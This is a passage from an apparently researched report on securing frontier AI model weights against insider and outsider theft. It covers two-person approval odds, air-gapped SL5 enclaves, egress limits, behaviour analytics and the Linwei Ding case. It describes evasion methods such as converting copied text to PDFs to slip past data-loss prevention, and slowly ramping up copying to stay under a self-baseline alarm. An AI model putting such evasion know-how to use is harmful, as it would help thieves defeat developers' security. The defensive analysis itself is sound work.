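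Under two-party authorization, a thief needs two compromised people. The chance that exactly one of the 50 people is compromised is 50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹, or about 30.6 percent. Subtracting this from the 39.5 percent chance that at least one is compromised leaves about a 9 percent chance that two or more are. Better vetting and a shorter access list reduce this chance further.

| Authorised people | Chance for each | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
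|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 39% | 9% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 22% | 3% |
| 12 | 1% | 11% | 0.6% |

Halving each person's risk cuts the danger from a lone thief by less than half and from a pair by more than two-thirds. Shortening the access list to 12 people has an even larger effect, which supports the RAND experts who wanted to limit authorised access to the low tens of people.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each person is compromised independently. A single flaw exposed several accounts to the Hacktron researchers. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year of a shared failure that compromises everyone on the list. With 50 people, the chance that at least two are compromised rises from about 9 to 11 percent. With 12 people, it rises from 0.6 to 2.6 percent, and most of the risk comes from the shared failure. A developer with a short list would therefore gain more from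 making the two approvals technically different, for example by requiring separate devices and sign-in systems, than from removing another name.

The calculation also assumes that an honest approver always stops a theft. Someone who receives 20 routine requests a day may approve the next one without reading it. If honest approvers pass half of all malicious requests, the chance of a successful theft rises from 9 percent to about 24 percent. If they pass nine in ten, it rises to 36 percent, and the second approval adds almost no protection. A developer could measure this by submitting fake requests that should be rejected and counting how many are approved.

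A bribed interpretability researcher will ask for the checkpoint she is supposed to be studying and describe her project truthfully, so even an attentive colleague should approve the request. Requiring that approval helps only if the access it grants doesn't let her take a copy away. Anthropic reasonably claims that its system makes the compromise of a single account less likely to expose the weights. But the company treated sophisticated insiders, including people who can request temporary access to systems that process the weights, as outside the scope of those protections.

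Collusion is harder than the 9 percent figure suggests, since two compromised people may work for different attackers and never find out about each other. Looking for a partner is also risky, because the first person approached may report it. Selecting the approver at random makes collusion harder still. A requester who can choose the approver needs only one accomplice, but if the system picks at random from the other 49 people, a request has only about a 2 percent chance of reaching that accomplice, and each failed attempt gives an honest colleague a reason to ask questions. The US guidance reproduced by Thiergart and colleagues suggests rotating the duty for the same reason.

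Thiergart and colleagues would also require at least one SenL-5 custodian to take part in any operation on the weights. If five of the 50 people are custodians, the chance that at least two people are compromised, including at least one custodian, is just under 2 percent. This estimate still assumes a 1 percent risk for everyone, but an attacker who learns who the custodians are will concentrate on them.

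The approval also has to be impossible to skip. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting the secret that unlocks the weights so that neither person can use it alone. With ordinary approval software, an administrator may be able to mark a request as approved, or the company may allow exceptions for emergencies. In 2025 Anthropic said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. If ten on-call engineers may open the weights alone during an outage, for example, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is about 10 percent, slightly more than the risk from all possible pairs among the 50.

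## Access that depends on where the request comes from

A developer can guard against some failures of identity checks by adding restrictions based on location. It might accept requests for the weights only from its own network, or keep the weights in a building from which they are hard to remove. These two measures work and fail in different ways.

### Evidence about the requester, or a boundary around the data

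A server can use the location of a request as *evidence* of who sent it. If the request comes from an address on the office network, or an employee's badge opened the front door that morning, the server treats the requester as more likely to be an employee. This evidence is weak. An IP address, the number that identifies a connection on a network, shows where traffic last came from but not who sent it. A thief who controls an employee's laptop sends requests from that laptop's address. A remote-access service that gives the employee's home computer an office address will give one to anyone who signs in as her. A badge record shows that someone carried the badge, but not that it was the employee.

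A location can also be a boundary that the data cannot cross. If the machines that hold the weights have no connection to the internet, a thief in another country cannot download the file, even by impersonating an authorized user.

Under zero trust, a request's location is never enough to grant access, but it can be a reason to refuse access. High-security designs that keep the weights in a physically secured facility with no outside network connection are therefore compatible with zero trust, as long as requests from inside the facility must also meet other requirements.

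Suppose an intruder has a 10 percent chance of getting into the building and, independently, a 10 percent chance of obtaining working credentials. A server that accepts any request from inside the building gives him a 10 percent chance of success, as does one that accepts valid credentials from anywhere. Requiring both lowers his chance to 1 percent. A bribed employee already has both, so this requirement doesn't stop her from opening the file, but the boundary can still make it hard for her to take the file away.

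A developer can also safely use weak evidence, such as network location, if it uses that evidence only to refuse requests. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes a rule that rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. The rule is meant to make stolen tokens useless on an attacker's own machines. A similar rule on OpenAI's code repository would probably have stopped the Hacktron researchers, who connected from outside the company with genuine tokens. It would not stop a thief who works through an employee's laptop while the laptop is connected to an approved network.

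### Rooms inside rooms: the SL5 design

The draft SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) relies heavily on boundaries. It confines all work on the most dangerous models to an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. This network can span several buildings, such as a data centre and a research office in San Francisco. Traffic between them passes through two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. The network's isolation therefore depends on both physical separation and encryption. Data from outside must wait in a separate staging area while software screens it for planted attacks and people review what the software flags.

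This network contains the weight enclaves, which are isolated sets of machines that hold the weights and do everything that requires direct access to them. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility. It runs only software that the developer has tested, approved and signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively there. The ban on interactive coding will be difficult for interpretability researchers, who often decide what to look at next based on the last result. Experiments that the AI models devise run outside the enclaves, on confined machines with few permissions.

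The rooms follow part of ICD 705, the US directive on facilities for the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, soundproofed shell, with no windows except where safety codes require them. Shielding blocks the radio signals that electronic equipment gives off, which a nearby eavesdropper might use to reconstruct data. Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones inside. People enter one at a time through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, after giving more than one proof of identity. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is lying open, or 15 if it is locked away. How much of the directive a developer adopts depends on whether it fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of algorithmic insights.

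Two people from the highest sensitivity tier, SenL-5, must be on site at all times. This takes 336 hours of work a week, or nine people on 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays. Three sites would need about 27 people. They don't all need permission to open the weights, but each can stand beside the machines that store them. This is in some tension with the view of some of RAND's experts that at most a few dozen people should have authorised access.

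The research office is a bigger problem. Every desk with access to the air-gapped network has to be inside one of these rooms. Anyone below SenL-5 needs an escort there, which, taken literally, means that every researcher at such a desk must either hold that level or work beside someone who does. A company with 200 researchers would have to vet most of them to the highest level or post escorts throughout the office. A later version of the standard will probably have to relax one of the two rules.

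For a private developer, Thiergart and colleagues let the company's chief security officer or site manager certify the rooms, but they list as unresolved whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Official guidance is at an early stage. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a first public draft from NIST that analyses threats and security gaps in data centres built for AI. The agenda NIST (2026) published for a workshop on the subject lists talks on the SL5 overlay and on a RAND standard for SL3.

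As drafted, the design can't serve a model to customers, because the public can't reach anything on the network. Thiergart and colleagues designed it this way because their main case is a developer close to automating its own research, whose best model may be worth more used inside the company than sold to customers. But if the developer later sells access to the same model, it needs a second copy of the weights outside the air gap, and a thief will target that copy instead.

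### Training spread over several sites

Large developers may want to train one model in several data centres at once. The chips then have to keep exchanging updates so that they all work on the same model, and each full set of updates can be about as large as the model. The draft standard prohibits enclaves at different sites from connecting directly over a network, and it requires any transfer too large for an enclave's outbound limit to travel on encrypted drives.

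The delay could rule out ordinary training. If a run takes 100,000 steps and the sites exchange updates after each one, it would take 274 years with one delivery of drives a day. If each site could work alone for long stretches and the run needed only 100 exchanges, the deliveries would take a little over three months, though the model might learn less well. Thiergart and colleagues mention one such arrangement, a daily exchange by drive during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but call it speculative.

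They leave open whether any long-distance connection can be made safe against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. A later version could allow fast links between enclaves if it can. Otherwise, a developer that accepts this standard may have to train each protected model at one site, which limits the model's size to what that site can power.

Moving data on drives also shifts the risk of theft from the cable to the courier. If the drive is encrypted, a thief cannot read it without the key, so the key should never travel with the drive, and no courier should be able to obtain it.

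### How long a model takes to leave

An enclave needs some kind of exit, since a model is of no use if its answers never get out. An egress limit caps how fast data may pass through that exit. The time a thief needs is

time = size / rate.

Transferring one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. A thief can shorten this by compressing the file. Many models still work tolerably when each weight is stored in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size and the 93 days to about 23.

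| Rate at the exit | One terabyte | After fourfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 32 Mbit/s | 2.9 days | 17 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 7.6 months |

The limit doesn't depend on recognising a theft, which is its great advantage. A thief might disguise the weights as ordinary answers so well that no filter detects them, but the disguised data still counts towards the limit. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that someone who has taken over the software cannot raise it. They also want the developer to test the exit regularly by trying to get data out.

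The cap has to cover all the exits together, because ten exits of 1 megabit per second each would let the terabyte out in about nine days. A smaller model with 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes and would pass through just one of those exits in less than two days. If that model is also worth protecting, the developer has to set the cap low enough to protect it too.

A cap on outgoing data rests on an assumption that Thiergart and colleagues state: the model must be much larger than the outputs that have to leave. This assumption fails for public services. A service that sends a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends 4 megabytes a second, or a terabyte of legitimate answers every 2.9 days. The developer can't set the cap below its customers' traffic. A thief who managed to hide the weights in 5 percent of that traffic would need about 58 days to send a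 terabyte of uncompressed weights, and the developer would have to detect the theft during that time because the cap wouldn't stop it.

An internal service can have a much tighter limit. If 500 researchers each receive 50 tokens a second continuously, together they take about 116 days to receive a terabyte. The advantage shrinks when the users are AI agents, because ten thousand agents reading at the same speed would receive a terabyte in 5.8 days. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard for automated research, which could easily involve that many agents. They suggest moving the heaviest users of data inside the enclave and removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave. If that reasoning made up nine-tenths of the text, removing it would lengthen the 5.8 days to 58. They don't specify a rate, because the right one depends on the model and the attacker.

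A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive in their pocket. Taking two terabytes out of the building in ten minutes is equivalent to a connection of about 27 gigabits per second, which is why the enclave needs the mantraps and the second person.

### Anthropic's limits since 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had put "preliminary" egress limits on the environments that hold its weights. It called them experimental, whereas many of its other new measures followed established practice elsewhere. It expected to lower the rates over time until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before anyone noticed, even after compromising much of the rest of its systems. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic explained that security systems could block suspicious traffic when they detected unusual bandwidth use.

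To cap outbound traffic, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It reported that this work improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions, even before the limits were tight. Google had gone through something similar when it moved its staff off the privileged office network.

The February 2026 Risk Report no longer calls the bandwidth limits "preliminary". It lists them first among ten notable controls and describes them as making the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It gives no rate, so the claim is hard to assess. Copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. At 100 megabits per second it would take about 44 hours, which is still short enough to finish over a weekend.

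Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, still listed the egress limits. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls without indicating which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the egress limits have important exceptions. The blogger also reports that Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. Each additional site also needs egress limits.

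Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap in May 2026, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. In October the roadmap reported a prototype of Anthropic's main workflows under extreme security, including environments for measuring the loss of productivity. Anthropic had not prioritised equally strong physical controls. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", and it added new goals for the physical security of its data centres.

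This is progress towards a boundary, though so far mostly on the network side. A prototype without the matching secure rooms can test whether researchers could work behind an air gap, but not whether the weights would be safe from someone in the building.

### OpenAI's offline systems

OpenAI also tightened its security in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which is based on a Financial Times report, describes internal systems that stay offline unless someone explicitly approves internet access. OpenAI also introduced biometric access controls, which identify people by a physical feature such as a fingerprint, made entry to its data centres stricter, and separated information by project. The company described the changes as part of a broader investment in security, not a response to a particular incident.

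Keeping systems offline by default applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to network connections. It protects less than an air gap does, because data can still leave through an approved connection. Its protection depends on how many systems have approval, how long each approval lasts and who can grant one. A count of the people with effective access should include those who approve connections, since one of them could open a path for a thief.

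A boundary around the weights may also leave other files exposed. In July 2026, a year after the reported changes, the Hacktron researchers used a stolen token to enter an OpenAI repository from outside. The break-in shows that some of OpenAI's internal code was not behind the same kind of barrier as the weights. The repository probably held no weights, so the break-in isn't evidence that the offline systems failed.

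### Borrowed badges, remote staff and memorised secrets

Someone can get through an ordinary office door with a borrowed badge or by following a colleague who holds it open. Biometric checks make borrowing much harder, and mantraps are designed to stop people from following others in. Under the SL5 rules, an impostor who got through would also face the two people inside, who presumably know their colleagues. These measures protect less well against people who have a good reason to be there. A technician sent to replace a faulty part has to touch the machines, and an escort may not be able to tell a correct repair from a harmful one.

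Access rules can keep both people and data inside a secure boundary, or only the data, and the difference matters for remote staff. A researcher at home cannot use the SL5 network and has to travel to a room that meets the standard, with the drawbacks of on-site work. A less strict design could let her run the model from her laptop while the weights stay on a cluster with limited outbound bandwidth. An attacker who took over the laptop could then run the model for as long as her permission lasted, but copying a terabyte at 1 megabit per second would take 93 days.

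Such an arrangement can still let unauthorised people use a model, as an incident at Anthropic in April 2026 shows. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at outside data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic reported that nobody accessed the weights, and it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

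Boundaries protect weights partly because the files are so large, but many other secrets are small. A thousand-word description of a training method takes up about 6 kilobytes, which a 1-megabit-per-second connection can send in a twentieth of a second, so no practical egress limit can stop it from leaving. The same is true of the key to an encrypted copy of the weights. A typical key has 256 bits, which can be written as 64 characters, and a determined person could memorise it. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the keys inside the AI chips, where the host computer cannot read them, so that nobody has a key to memorise. Encrypted computation on the chip depends on the same kind of storage.

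An algorithmic insight can't stay locked in a chip, because people have to understand it to use it. Soundproof walls and a ban on microphones may prevent someone from recording a conversation about it, as federal agents accuse the OpenAI engineer of planning to do in a conference room. But an engineer who took part in the conversation can still remember it when she goes home.

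## Access that depends on behaviour

A bribed researcher who uses her own key at her own desk passes every check on identity and location, so a developer can also make access depend on what people do once they are in. Behaviour analytics software builds a baseline of normal activity for each person and machine, and the system rechecks, narrows or withdraws access when activity departs from it.

Behaviour-based access control assumes that a thief has to do something an honest colleague would not, and that the records will show the difference. This often holds for an outsider with a stolen account, who has to search for what to steal, but it holds less well for an employee who steals files she opens every week.

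### From logging to risk-adaptive access

Companies use the word "monitoring" for very different systems. *Logging* only records who opened what and when. *After-the-fact detection* searches those records later, perhaps overnight. *Real-time blocking* refuses an action as it happens because it breaks a rule, such as a ban on uploads to personal accounts. *Risk-adaptive access* continually estimates how suspicious a session looks and adjusts the user's permissions to match, so they might still be able to read files but no longer copy them.

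A fast response matters a great deal for weights, because a two-terabyte model can be copied out in 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, and logs can't recover it. Even if software reacts within five minutes, 375 gigabytes will have left, almost a fifth of the file. Slower methods become useful again with an egress limit. At 1 megabit per second, a full day of copying removes about 11 gigabytes, or half a percent of the model, so searching the logs overnight would be quick enough. Documents are small enough to leave at once, whatever the limit.

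### Signals, baselines and scores

The usual signals are how much someone reads, what hours they work, whether they open repositories they have never used, and whether they copy material to another application, a drive or a personal account. None of these proves wrongdoing, since people also work late before deadlines and open unfamiliar repositories when they change projects.

The software therefore needs a baseline to compare each signal with. One common baseline is the person's own history. The NIST publication on zero trust by Rose and colleagues gives the example of an employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day and suddenly asks for more than 100. The other is a peer group, such as the rest of the employee's team.

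Comparing someone with her own past and comparing her with her peers can give different results. Suppose an engineer has opened an average of 50 internal documents a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much her days vary) of 15. Today she opens 125, which is five standard deviations above her average and looks alarming. But her team has just started a new project, and its members opened an average of 100 documents each today, with a standard deviation of 25. She is only one standard deviation above that average, so the peer comparison explains her behaviour. Some people in a research lab do work that nobody else does, however, and they have no peer group for this comparison.

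A scoring system turns the signals into points and adds them up. For example, a developer might give 30 points for unusual volume, 20 for an unfamiliar repository, 10 for a late hour and 25 for copying into another application.

| Score | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 30 | Access continues |
| 30 to 59 | The person touches her security key again and gives a reason |
| 60 to 79 | She can read files but not copy them |
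| 80 and above | The session ends and an analyst calls her |

A researcher who starts a new project late one evening, and reads a lot to catch up, scores 60 and loses the ability to copy. A thief who pastes modest amounts of text from familiar documents into a notes application during office hours scores 25, which triggers no response. These scores are invented, but any system that adds up unusual facts will have trouble detecting a thief who does few unusual things.

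The mild responses are probably the most useful. Employees can easily tolerate a false alarm if they only have to touch a security key, so the developer can set the threshold for that response low. Requiring a touch stops someone in another country who has hijacked an employee's session, but it doesn't stop the employee from misusing her own access.

### Why most alarms are false

Thieves are rare, and this limits what any detector can achieve. Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff who each work 250 days a year. That makes 750,000 person-days, of which 20 are malicious. The detector catches 90 percent of the malicious days and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the innocent ones. The share of alarms that are true is

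true alarms / all alarms = (0.9 × 20) / (0.9 × 20 + 0.001 × 749,980) = 18 / 768, or about 2.3 percent.

A detector that caught all 20 malicious days would raise the share of alarms that are true to only 2.6 percent. Reducing the false-alarm rate would help far more, but the rate would have to fall to about 0.0024 percent, roughly a fortieth of the original, before there were as many true alarms as false ones.

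Axelsson (2000) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example was a computer system that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would leave a third of the alarms false.

| People watched | Malicious person-days | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
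|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 18 | 750 | 2.3% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 0.01% | 18 | 75 | 19% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 0.0024% | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| 50 who can read the weights | 5 | 0.1% | 4.5 | 12.5 | 26% |

The last row covers the case where a quarter of the malicious days fall among the 50 people who can read the weights. The same mediocre detector does about eleven times better in this group because it monitors fewer innocent people. A short access list therefore reduces the number of possible thieves and makes monitoring more useful.

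Published detectors do not yet achieve the rates that the larger group would need. *Analyzing Data Granularity Levels for Insider Threat Detection Using Machine Learning* (Le, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood, 2020) reports catching up to 85 percent of malicious insiders with a false-positive rate of 0.78 percent. If that rate applied to each of the 750,000 person-days a year at the company with 3,000 staff, it would produce about 5,850 false alarms a year, or 23 each working day. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues, 2017) ranked activity by how unusual it was, and placed malicious events at about the 95.5th percentile on average. At the same company, more than 33,000 person-days a year would fall above that percentile.

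Both teams used the CERT dataset, a synthetic imitation of a company's logs generated by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers had to decide in advance how the thieves would behave, so a detector may do well partly because invented thieves are more regular than real ones. Real companies have few confirmed thefts to test against and little reason to publish them.

A 2.3 percent share is high enough to justify looking into each alarm, but far too low to justify accusing anyone. There would be about three alarms a day, which one or two analysts could investigate. If every alarm locked an account, though, the company would lock out innocent people 750 times a year, or once for every four employees.

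### Decoy files and data-loss prevention

A decoy file avoids much of the base-rate problem because nobody has a legitimate reason to open it. A developer might create a fake checkpoint with an attractive name, place it beside the real ones and raise an alarm whenever anyone reads it. In *The Cuckoo's Egg*, Stoll (1989) describes filling a laboratory computer with invented documents about missile defence to keep an intruder connected long enough for investigators to trace him.

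Suppose a folder holds 40 real checkpoints and five decoys. An intruder who copies ten files at random has about a 73 percent chance of taking at least one decoy. If he copies only one, the chance is 11 percent. An employee who already knows which checkpoint she wants will never touch a decoy, so the method works mainly against outsiders exploring with a stolen account. It also needs some upkeep, because backup programs, search tools and AI agents may open every file in a folder, and each needs an exception that a thief could try to exploit.

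Data-loss prevention software inspects data leaving the company. It may compare a file's fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents, with those of protected files. It may also search for confidentiality labels or telltale phrases, or check where the data is going. An exact fingerprint stops matching if a single character changes. Software that looks for similar passages is harder to evade, but it raises more false alarms, and encryption defeats it. The software also cannot detect a phone photographing a screen, or a hidden recorder like the one federal agents allege an OpenAI engineer used.

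### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

Court documents describe how one engineer got past several of these checks. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software for its supercomputing data centres, where it trains and runs AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job entitled him to read confidential material about the hardware, the software and the models they supported.

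Ding began uploading that material to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued periodically until 2 May 2023. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put the total at more than 500 files. Prosecutors raised it to more than 1,000, or about three a day, in a second indictment the following year. The files covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a specialised network card. Neither indictment lists model weights among the stolen trade secrets.

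Within a month of the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, had offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. In one document, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google had most of the commonly recommended security controls. It required two-factor authentication, identified each device before letting it onto the network, and restricted the most sensitive files to employees whose jobs related to them. It logged transfers to outside storage services and ran data-loss prevention software. It also compared badge scans with network logins, and generated an "Impossible Location Signal" for the security team if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another.

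Ding passed the identity checks because he was the authorised user of an authorised laptop. He copied text from the source files into Apple's Notes application, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* quotes the Justice Department's claim that this evaded the data-loss prevention software. The new PDFs probably lacked the original files' names, labels and fingerprints. Sending them to a Google service may also have helped, since traffic to Google's cloud would hardly stand out at Google.

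Google did not notice until about 2 December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, but he did not mention the earlier uploads. He booked a one-way ticket to Beijing on 14 December and resigned on 26 December.

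Information from outside Google's network led the company to discover Ding's year of uploads. On about 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It suspended his access, searched his network history and found the uploads. In footage from the building's entrance, investigators also saw another employee scanning Ding's badge on three days in December. Ding had asked the employee to do this to make it look as though he was at work.

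Google therefore had records of the thefts for up to 19 months before anyone connected them. Ding kept his network access for almost four weeks after the first alarm. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, so the download came after he signed the statement.

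The base-rate figures make the investigator's mistake easier to understand. With 750 false alarms for every 18 true ones, an analyst hears roughly 42 innocent explanations for each guilty one, and Ding's explanation was plausible. Nobody outside Google knows its actual rates, but a simple rule would have helped whatever they were. It would require investigators to search the whole history of anyone who uploads protected files to a personal account before accepting an explanation.

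Statistical baselines would probably have helped less, because Ding took a few files at a time from material he was entitled to read. A flat ban on uploads to personal accounts from laptops with access to chip designs would have been a better defence, and it would not have required judging what was normal for him. A nationality rule based on US export law would have missed him, because the deemed-export rule exempts permanent residents and he became one in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

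A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that a wide range of Google's employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected this defence, but such wide access may still have been a weakness in Google's access lists, because a group limited to people with relevant jobs can be very large.

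On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) also reports nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for the seriousness of the theft, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned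 over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Other thieves have received harsher sentences than Ding. The US Department of Justice reported a 46-month sentence for an engineer who had transferred more than 3,600 files, some of them on technology for detecting missile launches. A log deters theft only if the thief expects someone to read it and expects a severe punishment, and Ding's sentence may not deter someone with a well-funded start-up waiting.

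### xAI's allegations against Xuechen Li

xAI has accused Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer who intended to join OpenAI, of stealing trade secrets. According to heise online's *No plausible claim*, which cites Reuters, xAI alleges in a civil lawsuit that Li admitted taking its entire source code, and asked a court to stop him from working at OpenAI. These claims remain unproven.

xAI also sued OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time but to no misconduct by OpenAI itself, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. She dismissed an amended version on 15 June, this time with prejudice, which means that xAI can't file it again. ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters story,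 gives her reasons: xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that its engineers knew he might have. Neither ruling decided whether Li took the code, which is the subject of xAI's separate case against him.

The June ruling suggests that a developer can't count on the courts to hold a rival responsible after an employee leaves. Lin reasoned that asking a new recruit about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). If xAI's central allegation is true, one engineer could copy all of its code, which is a more basic problem than detection.

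### Irregular work, slow theft and the last month

Researchers' access is hard to monitor because it is normally irregular. Suppose an interpretability researcher reads 20 gigabytes on nine days out of ten and loads a two-terabyte checkpoint on the tenth. Her average is 218 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 594. An alarm set three standard deviations above her average would trigger at 2,000 gigabytes, the size of the checkpoint she routinely loads. A slightly lower threshold would cause 25 false alarms in a year of 250 working days, but a slightly higher one would let her take a whole checkpoint without triggering the alarm.

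The software should check where she sends checkpoints rather than how much data she moves, because her work requires loading them onto the research cluster and never copying them anywhere else. A just-in-time system also records what she asked for and why, so the software can compare her activity with her stated purpose instead of relying on her past behaviour.

A thief can avoid detection by changing his behaviour slowly if the software judges him against his own recent activity. Suppose an alarm sounds when someone copies more than 1.5 times his daily average over the previous 30 working days. A thief who normally copies 10 gigabytes a day to his workstation increases the amount by 1 percent each day. He is never more than about 16 percent above his recent average, so the alarm doesn't sound. After 250 working days he is copying about 120 gigabytes a day and has taken 11 terabytes in total,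 compared with 2.5 at his original rate. The extra 8.5 terabytes is enough for four copies of a two-terabyte model.

Comparing him with his colleagues would help. If they still copy 10 gigabytes a day, an alarm set at twice their average would catch him after about 70 working days, when he had taken some 300 gigabytes more than a typical colleague. But a thief who knew the threshold could stay just below it and take nearly 2.5 extra terabytes in a year. A cap on the total amount of data that can leave, enforced at the exit, stays the same however much people usually copy.

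Employees who are about to leave deserve closer attention, but a developer often learns that they are leaving too late. The US Department of Justice alleges that an Apple engineer named Wang accepted a job with the US subsidiary of a Chinese company in November 2017 and waited more than four months to tell Apple. Apple reviewed its access logs after he left in April 2018 and found that he had opened large amounts of sensitive material in his last days at the company.

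When an employee gives notice, a developer can narrow their access and search their past activity that same day. The search has to go back further than a month. In Ding's case, a search of the 30 days before his resignation would have found only the December uploads. It would have had to go back 238 days to reach the last of the earlier uploads and 584 days to reach the first. Keeping at least two years of logs for sensitive files seems a small burden, especially as the developer needs to search them closely only when someone leaves or an alarm goes off.

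### Watching staff without silencing them

Researchers who can easily find other jobs may leave an employer that watches them too closely. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled earlier studies and found slightly lower job satisfaction and slightly more stress among monitored workers, with no clear gain in performance. It also found slightly more misconduct, which counts against the hope that monitoring keeps people honest. The effects were small, and tracking how well people work is different from logging who opens a model, so this is weak evidence that security monitoring would drive researchers away.

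The effect on whistleblowing is a more serious worry. An employee who believes her company is hiding a danger may open documents outside her project, copy them late at night and then resign. Software that scores behaviour can't distinguish her from a thief. Even if nobody intends to punish her, she may keep quiet because she knows the company records what she reads.

Since 2016, US trade-secret law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But an AI model may be dangerous without anyone breaking the law. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of AI developers asked for an anonymous channel for raising such concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation. If that channel lets an employee identify a document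 without copying it, she can report a danger without doing anything that resembles theft.

Monitoring can also be narrower than staff fear. A developer can track access to weights, sensitive code and research documents without monitoring private messages or the reporting channel, and can tell staff in writing what it collects. Thiergart and colleagues propose that employees acknowledge the monitoring at every sensitivity level, including the lowest. Alerts can hide the employee's name until a second person agrees that the case needs a closer look.

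The analysts also need to be monitored, because they could switch off an alert to help a thief or search the logs to find a whistleblower. The developer should record every search and keep the monitoring team outside the research managers' control. A manager who wanted to know who had read an embarrassing safety evaluation would then have to ask another department, and the request would be on record.

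## Letting people use weights without copying them

Monitoring works poorly on an interpretability researcher because her job includes loading the same two-terabyte file that a thief would want. A developer can avoid this problem by giving her the results of computations on the weights instead of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues list interpretability among the tasks that need direct access to the weights, but they mean that the systems doing the work need this access. The researcher only needs to send instructions to those systems and receive the results.

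### Five grades of access

Some research tasks expose more of the model than others, so a developer can give each researcher only the access their task requires.

| What the researcher does | What an interface can withhold | What she could still misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Samples outputs | Weights, activations, the probabilities behind each token, intermediate reasoning | Answers, which can train an imitation |
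| Fine-tunes through an interface | The weights before and after the change | A model without its safety training |
| Reads internal activations | Weights, layers she doesn't need, raw values where a summary is enough | Data that reveals parts of the weights |
| Edits weights | The values before and after the edit | The power to sabotage the model, or to deduce its weights |
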